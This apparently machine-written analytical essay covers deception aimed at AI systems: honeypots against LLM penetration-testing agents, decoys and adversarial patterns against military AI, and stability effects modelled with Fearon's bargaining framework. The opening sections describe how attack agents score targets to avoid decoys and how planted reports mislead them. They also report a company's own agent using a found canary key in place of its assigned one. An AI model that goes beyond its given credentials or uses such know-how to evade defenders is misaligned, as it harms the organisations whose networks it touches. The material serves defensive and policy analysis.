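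Recognizing decoys helps an attacker in any case. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, built a test network of 20 machines, eight of them decoys. An agent that attacked three at random would hit at least one decoy 81% of the time. Rejecting 19% of the decoys first would lower that chance to about 75%, and rejecting 97% would lower it to about 5%. The lower figures hold only if the agent can examine a machine without setting off its alarm. On an internal network, any contact with a decoy is suspicious, so examining one may expose the agent.

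### Suspicion as a defence

Attackers who know that some machines are fake have to spend effort questioning whether each one is real. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those told that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

Agents can also become too suspicious. Tracebit planted a false security report that described real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and stopped before attacking targets they could have exploited. For four of the models, fewer runs reached any objective when the report was used alone. The trick requires only a document, but it works only while agents trust such reports. If every company labelled its real servers as decoys, attackers would learn to ignore the label.

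The agent that Xie and colleagues designed weighs suspicion against reward. It gives each machine a score $b$ between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks, and a score $V$ for how serious its weakness is. The machine's value as a target is then

$$r = bV - (1-b)P,$$

where $P$, set at 0.438, is the penalty for entering a decoy. A convincing machine with a moderate weakness ($b = 0.9$, $V = 0.6$) scores about 0.50. A doubtful one with a severe weakness ($b = 0.5$, $V = 0.98$) scores 0.27, so the agent attacks the convincing one first. It also subtracts points for money already spent on a machine, and rejects any machine it judges to be a decoy before entering.

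This saves the attacker money, but it also lets the defender make a real server look enough like a known decoy that it drops to the bottom of the list or off it. The defender can similarly manipulate the check the agent runs after breaking in. In the test network, real machines could send messages out and decoys could not, but many companies also restrict outgoing traffic from real servers.

### What decoys cost the defender

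Honeypots have traditionally produced few false alarms because honest employees have no reason to use them. But a company's own AI assistants can take the bait. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a canary key it found instead, and lost its access. If a company's assistants carry out 10,000 tasks a day and take the bait once in 10,000 tasks, they cause about 30 false alarms a month. With one real intrusion a month, only about 3% of alarms would be correct. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

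Decoys also become easier to detect if they aren't updated. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that identified 7,605 honeypots on the internet, each from a single message. More than a quarter had gone at least 31 months without an update. Once somebody publishes a sign that identifies a type of decoy, every copy stays recognisable until its owner changes it. An attacker can add the sign to an agent's prompt in minutes, so the attacker may adapt far faster than the defender. Generating new decoys for each attack could make published signs less useful, though the software that generates them may leave recognisable signs too.

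A neglected decoy can help the attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an intruder disable one honeypot without its owner noticing and make a second one report false information. They told the developers before publishing.

In September 2026 the US cyber security agency CISA urged businesses to use decoys, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots*. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) doubts that most will. He has watched several waves of interest in deception fade because security teams treated it as optional and had more urgent work. AI attacks strengthen the case for decoys, but they also give those teams more urgent work. He suggests that teams add decoys to existing projects, such as managing passwords or deploying AI agents.

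## What happens to stability when both sides do this

A decoy on a company's network can waste an intruder's time, but it cannot start a war. Two armed forces that prepare to mislead each other's AI might start one without wanting to. China already trains to make enemy AI "chase phantoms", in the words of Defense One, and American officers have proposed much the same. The case for thinking this contest dangerous runs as follows:

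1. Each side knows its own tricks but not the other's.
2. A trick loses value once the enemy has seen it, and may also stop working when the enemy updates its systems.
3. Both sides therefore have reason to hide their tricks in peacetime and to use them early in a crisis.
4. Systems pushed into unfamiliar conditions fail in ways that neither side predicted.
5. Commanders cannot quickly tell a malfunction from a deception or an attack.

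Nobody has shown that a war began or spread because one side deceived the other's AI. The argument rests on models of bargaining, older episodes, and the behaviour of AI systems in tests and markets.

### Hidden advantages and the room for a deal

War costs both sides something, so governments could in principle agree on roughly the result they expect from fighting and save the cost. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked what stops them. In his model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured in shares of the prize. Fighting is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. Both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between

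$$p - c_A \quad\text{and}\quad p + c_B .$$

The model assumes that both sides know $p$. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at $p$ and B puts its own at $r$. A will accept no less than $p - c_A$, and B no less than $r - c_B$. A deal exists only if these demands add up to no more than 1, which means that

$$p + r - 1 \;\le\; c_A + c_B .$$

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates together exceed 1, since the true chances must add up to 1. The right side is the total cost of the war.

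| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Cost of war to each | Each demands at least | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.53 | None |

Secret tricks could produce the second row. Two evenly matched states might each have a hidden way of blinding the other's targeting systems. Either trick would raise its owner's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 if the enemy had nothing similar. Each government counts its own trick and leaves out the other's, so both estimate 0.7, but the tricks cancel out and each side's chance is still 0.5.

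The last two rows show that overconfidence does the most harm when leaders expect to lose little by fighting. Senior national security figures interviewed for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI could make going to war politically easier. If a government expects to lose only drones, mild optimism is enough to rule out a deal.

A rational government should be able to avoid this mistake. Fearon points out that only one probability can be true, whatever the two sides believe. A state that finds its rival equally confident should suspect that the rival knows something. If it allows for an enemy trick as good as its own, its estimate returns to 0.5. Britain and Germany made a similar allowance in 1942, when each held back its foil for fear that the other would copy it. The two sides could also tell each other what they have.

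Rival states seldom clear up their disagreement about who is stronger, because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Fearon argues that this incentive, rather than ignorance alone, keeps rational states from doing so. If a government announces that it can blind enemy drones, its rival can't tell from the announcement whether the claim is true, because a bluffing government would say the same thing.

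The officials who estimate the chance of victory may also lack the information to question it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that many participants in classified American war games lack clearance for the most secret programmes. They have to trust that those capabilities exist and will work, which one war-gamer compared to "magic pixie dust". Leaders briefed this way hear about an advantage but not how it might fail, and they hear nothing about the enemy's equivalent.

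### Why showing a trick can spoil it

A way of hiding from a particular sensor may stop working once the enemy learns about it, unlike a new tank. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret so that the Soviet navy would not make its boats quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Green and Long describe the dilemma: a state cannot deter anyone with a hidden capability, rivals may not believe an unproven claim to have one, and a demonstration helps the enemy counter it.

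Tricks against AI are especially easy to spoil in this way, because the fix may only take new training images and a software update. Countries can also share what they learn about these tricks. New America, a US think tank, says Russia is sharing lessons from its war in Ukraine with Iran, China and North Korea, and considers it almost certain that these include lessons about deception. The point about deception is an inference, but if it is right, a trick used against one of these countries may soon stop working against the others.

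However, some tricks still work after the other side discovers them. Ukrainian specialists have dismantled many Gerbera decoys, but a radar crew that cannot tell a decoy from an armed drone still has to shoot at both. KataGo's developers knew about its trouble with loops for more than a year without fixing it. Secrecy matters most for tricks that rely on surprise and much less for saturation attacks.

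States can also reveal an ability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false details about how. By 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends this approach in general, with states showing what a force can do but concealing the technical data. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) found that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if they doubt that the rival can respond. Washington released its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio in 1983, after a Korean airliner was shot down, partly because it expected the Soviet air defence forces to resist changing their procedures. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen) argues that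 a state may reveal a secret capability in a crisis to avoid using force, to make brinkmanship less risky or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

Software can be changed faster than a Cold War air defence force, so partly disclosing a trick is riskier when the trick targets AI. An owner who learns only that a classifier has failed already has a reason to search its logs. But an army could show that it is good at deception in general without showing the decoys it would use in war, for example by publicising an exercise in which other decoys defeated an AI-assisted opponent. In the bargaining model, this lowers the rival's estimate of its own chances, though the rival still has to guess how far to lower it.

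### The pressure to move first

Axelrod and Iliev's timing model favours early use of a trick that will soon stop working. If that gives the side that attacks first a large advantage, war can become attractive even when nobody is too optimistic. Suppose both sides agree that whoever attacks first wins with probability $f$. Each can choose to attack first, so each demands at least $f$ minus its costs, and a deal exists only if

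$$2f - 1 \;\le\; c_A + c_B .$$

Suppose the side that attacks first wins with probability $f = 0.65$, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Each side can then expect 0.55 from attacking first, so either could gain by breaking an agreement to split the prize equally. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Sharing information would not solve it, because no authority can enforce the two states' promises.

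A side can use a trick early without attacking, though, as Russia did when it put tyres on its bombers. Dummy launchers and camouflage mostly help the side that stays in place, and they reduce the gain from striking first. If they lowered $f$ to 0.55, each side would demand 0.45 and a deal would be possible again. Tricks that blind air defences or disguise an approaching force are more dangerous, because they are of little use without an immediate attack.

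In a crisis, a state may not be able to tell whether its rival is using deception to protect itself or to prepare an attack. If the rival moves launchers out of their bases and scatters them among dummies, it could be doing either. A state that begins to deceive for its own protection can therefore alarm the other side.

### Failures that neither side planned

An army that disguises its tanks wants enemy drones to miss them, but it doesn't know what the drones will do instead. The philosopher David Danks writes in IEEE Spectrum that people find it hard to predict both when an attack on an AI system will succeed and how the system will respond. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study, distinguishes attempts to cause one particular error from "random drop", where any error will do. Random drop is easier to achieve, so the easiest tricks for an army to carry out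 often have the least predictable results.

When both sides use AI, one side's failure can set off the other's. Suppose country A places decoys near a border to confuse country B's patrol drones. The drones start circling the decoys at low altitude, which they have never done. A's air defence software learned from B's normal patrols, so it classifies the circling as the start of an attack. By pushing B's system out of distribution, A has done the same to its own. Trading programs worsened conditions for one another in a similar way during the stock market crash of May 2010.

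Many failures are much less dangerous than this, such as when a drone overlooks a disguised tank and so doesn't fire at it. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's chief scientist, Kunertova (2026) concludes that military AI adds no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability to those that cyber attacks already exploit. She expects governments to respond to the damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved. But she also finds that the speed and opacity of these systems leave more room for miscalculation. Designers can make most failures the less dangerous kind by building systems that hold fire when unsure. The risk of escalation is therefore greatest with armed systems that are allowed to fire without human approval.

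### Malfunction, deception or attack

Kunertova warns that as military AI becomes more complex, accidents will happen in normal operation, and staff will struggle to tell them from foreign interference. If the symptoms look the same, a commander can only judge by how often each cause occurs.

Suppose a surveillance system breaks down about once a month, and the enemy interferes with it once in five years. That is 60 breakdowns for each case of interference, so if the system suddenly reports nothing along one stretch of border, the chance that the enemy is responsible is about 1.6%. In a crisis, the commander expects the enemy to interfere about once a month. If breakdowns remain as common as before, the chance that the enemy is responsible rises to 50%.

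But breakdowns also become more common, because crews work longer hours, both armies move in unusual ways, and the system meets situations its training did not cover. If it now breaks down three times a month, the chance of interference is only 25%. A commander who forgets that a crisis is itself a distribution shift will be twice as suspicious as the evidence warrants.

Danks thinks attacks on AI need not be destabilising if people stay in the loop, approving each decision, or on the loop, watching and able to intervene. People are hardly affected by the patterns that make a program mistake a turtle for a rifle, so they can notice the error and correct it. Human oversight is a good defence against crafted perturbations, which Danks mainly had in mind, but a weaker one against deliberate shift, because dummies and false routines also deceive people. Israeli analysts, for example, misread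 Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war.

Time to investigate may matter more than having a person present. At a workshop in Washington, Kunertova's team asked experts to rank responses to an imagined mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. The experts ranked diplomacy and electronic warfare highest, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They rejected a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable. This suggests that people who can talk a problem through start with mild responses, although none of the participants had suffered losses or faced a deadline.

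### How deception could prevent a war

The same uncertainty could make governments more careful. If each side suspects that the other has hidden tricks and doubts that its own AI will work, each may put its chance of winning at 0.4. If each also expects war losses worth 0.1 of what is at stake, it will demand a share of only 0.3, and the range of deals both would accept doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Uncertainty eliminates that range only when it makes both sides optimistic. Generals who have seen their targeting software fail against decoys in exercises have good reason to be pessimistic.

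Deception can also protect the weapons that deter a nuclear attack. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may fire them early in a crisis, and a rival that thinks it can destroy them all may be tempted to try. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on RAND workshops about this danger, and the resulting study concluded that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to track missiles could undermine stability in a crisis. North Korea, China and Russia use mobile launchers to make their missiles harder to find.

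In an invented example, a state has 100 launchers, and its rival has 200 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the rival can find every launcher, it aims two warheads at each and expects four to survive. If the defender adds 400 perfect decoys, the rival can target only 200 of the 500 objects, so it destroys about 32 real launchers and leaves 68. Even if better sensors let it rule out nine in ten decoys, about 13 launchers would survive. An attacker who expects 13 missiles in return, or isn't sure of the number, has little reason to strike first.

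Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI will help hiders more than finders. An army can study its own forces in full and use that knowledge to train programs that generate convincing false signals, while the searcher has only incomplete and possibly faked data. A program that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil those by adding artificial-looking flaws to its real radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans all this a "fog of war machine".

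Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) developed the idea in the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, their version would coordinate swarms of decoys, move troops while no satellite is overhead, invent radio traffic and sometimes reveal real units to add confusion. They also argue that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no amount of computing guarantees a correct picture in time. That limit applies to the hardest cases, so a searcher who needs only a good approximation may still get one unless the hider can keep producing hard cases. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report does not independently support his earlier view.

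Missile submarines are the most important thing to hide, and experts disagree about their future. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that might expose them and finds that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, sensors would then be decades ahead of anything its designers expected. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that an assessment of known technologies cannot account for discoveries AI has yet to make.

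The effect on stability depends heavily on what each side hides. Decoys around retaliatory missiles probably make war less likely, because missiles that can survive a first strike discourage one. Tricks that hide preparations for a sudden conventional attack probably make war more likely, because they improve the attacker's chance of surprise, as they did for Egypt in 1973. Geist and Blumenthal themselves expect a "more jittery world", in which neither side can judge the military balance. Even sincere attempts to build trust would suffer, because each side would suspect the other of showing it a sham. They expect both sides to become more vigilant, and more exhausted from staying that way.

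### Missile warning

Deceiving a missile warning system endangers the deceiver too. When a dummy tank draws fire, its owner loses only the dummy, but a faked missile attack could lead the target to fire real missiles at the cities of whoever staged it. Hiding a real launch is hardly safer in the long run, because a government that no longer trusts its warning sensors may keep its forces on higher alert or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital.

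A state may have to respond to an apparent attack before it can investigate what happened. In 2018 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, told reporters that the United States would have less than 15 minutes' warning of a North Korean launch. An investigation that could clear up a border incident may take days.

Warning systems have already failed in unfamiliar conditions that no enemy created. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. His reasoning worked because no one was trying to deceive him. An opponent faking an attack would make it look the way Soviet officers expected. An opponent could also cause repeated false alarms until crews stopped believing the warnings,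 much as Israeli leaders discounted warnings after the alert of May 1973.

Danks is much more worried about this use of AI than about AI that fires weapons. People cannot review everything that the world's sensors collect, so AI has to select what they see. Some of that processing happens on the sensor itself, which may pass on only its conclusions and discard the original image. An officer who doubted a report would then have nothing to check it against. Danks adds that even if the evidence survived, there might be no time to look at it. A person would still decide to launch, but would be relying on information that an enemy had manipulated.

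Mutual danger does not guarantee restraint. According to East German intelligence sources cited by Green and Long, in the early 1980s the United States developed a secret programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans gave no hint of it, since the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. A trick meant for a local war might also accidentally affect warning of a nuclear attack, because the infrared satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles also report battlefield launches.

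### What the law of war allows

The law of war permits most of the deception in this contest. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful *ruses*. It forbids *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by leading them to believe that they are legally entitled to protection or legally obliged to give it. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. Soldiers probably also commit it if they kill someone with a launcher that is still disguised as a bread van.

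Kwik asks whether an army can commit perfidy against a machine, for example by having its soldiers wear a pattern that makes enemy software label them as civilians or Red Cross staff. He leans towards no, because the rule protects people's trust and a program only carries out instructions. He thinks the argument for perfidy would be stronger if a human operator cancelled a strike because of the false label. He also doubts that making software detect nonexistent civilians on a roof counts as using human shields, since it puts no real civilian in danger. But if an army learned to distrust the label "civilian", it might start to ignore it, and real civilians would suffer.

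A trick that sends the enemy's fire towards civilians is a harder problem. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Traditionally, the side that drops a bomb is still the attacker even if misdirection makes it miss. The attacker must verify the target, take precautions, and call off the attack if it expects excessive harm to civilians. A defender has lighter duties, mainly to take constant care to spare civilians.

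The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding text written by experts, shifts the attacker's duties to the deceiver if the deceiver chooses what the enemy's weapon will hit, or intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. The duties stay with the weapon's owner if the deceiver merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate. Kwik would shift them whenever the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm, because the owner often cannot detect a crafted pattern in time.

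| Purpose of the trick | Is the deceiver an attacker, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Make it waste shots on anything else | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |
| Make it less accurate in general | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

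The owner must keep checking that its systems are reliable, whoever counts as the attacker. Kwik's reason for shifting responsibility applies less to an inflatable tank, which a careful operator might recognise, than to a printed pattern that nobody would notice. Still, an army that put inflatable tanks in a village square could easily foresee that villagers might be harmed.

These rules protect civilians but do little to stop a crisis from escalating. Unclear rules might even make a crisis worse. Kwik imagines a guard turret that shoots villagers because someone at the market has handed out bags with a misleading pattern. Each side could accuse the other of the attack, and a government that believed its own accusation might retaliate.

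### Agreements and precautions

Leaving nuclear warning systems alone is the most promising subject for an agreement, since both sides lose if the systems fail. It also has precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Their 1972 arms control treaties banned interference with the satellites and other equipment each side used to check compliance, as well as deliberate concealment that would impede those checks. New START, the last US–Russian treaty with such bans, expired in February 2026.

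Inspectors could not confirm under such an agreement that a state had no secret tricks, and they would not have found CANOPY WING. A ban on *using* or *testing* tricks against the other side's warning systems would be easier to check, because the victim might notice the attempt. Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about dummy launchers, which make a first strike harder but also make missiles harder to count. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not cover the AI systems that supply those humans with information.

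Direct communication could help after a strange incident. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 forbade American and Soviet ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other, and officers from both navies met regularly to discuss violations. A similar rule could forbid mock attacks that test how an enemy's automated defences react. Explanations over a hotline are less reliable, because a deceiver would also say "our drone malfunctioned". Logs might prove the malfunction, but they could also reveal the drone's weaknesses. Recalling the drone is more convincing and reveals less.

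Each state can also prepare *fallback modes*, which are simpler ways of operating when its AI becomes unreliable. A drone could stop firing without human approval whenever its inputs look unusual. The enemy might trigger this mode on purpose to put the drone out of action, and a perfect decoy would not trigger it. For stability, though, a drone that stops shooting is much better than one that shoots at the wrong thing. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep backup systems for relaying information, rehearse using them, and draw its early warning from varied sources. The German night fighters of 1943 recovered within weeks largely because they had already been testing a method that relied less on radar.

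Some of Kunertova's other proposals could both help and harm stability. She wants NATO to agree on what would trigger a response and to delegate authority in advance for when time is short. Clear thresholds reduce confusion, but delegation may remove the delay in which somebody could discover a mistake. She also recommends "deterrence by ambiguity", in which NATO displays its resilience but keeps its sensitive AI opaque to opponents. This makes the AI harder to attack, but opponents are also less able to judge NATO's strength or to tell whether a NATO system's odd behaviour is deliberate.

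A state can test its own systems against deception without anyone else's agreement. If its red team regularly fools its targeting software, it learns that its chance of winning is below 0.7, which helps to restore the room for a deal in Fearon's model. The tricks need testing too, because, as Holmes notes, a weapon too secret to practise with may perform badly or fail completely. The results of these tests can restrain a state only if they reach the people who decide on war, including leaders who would otherwise hear only that a secret advantage exists.
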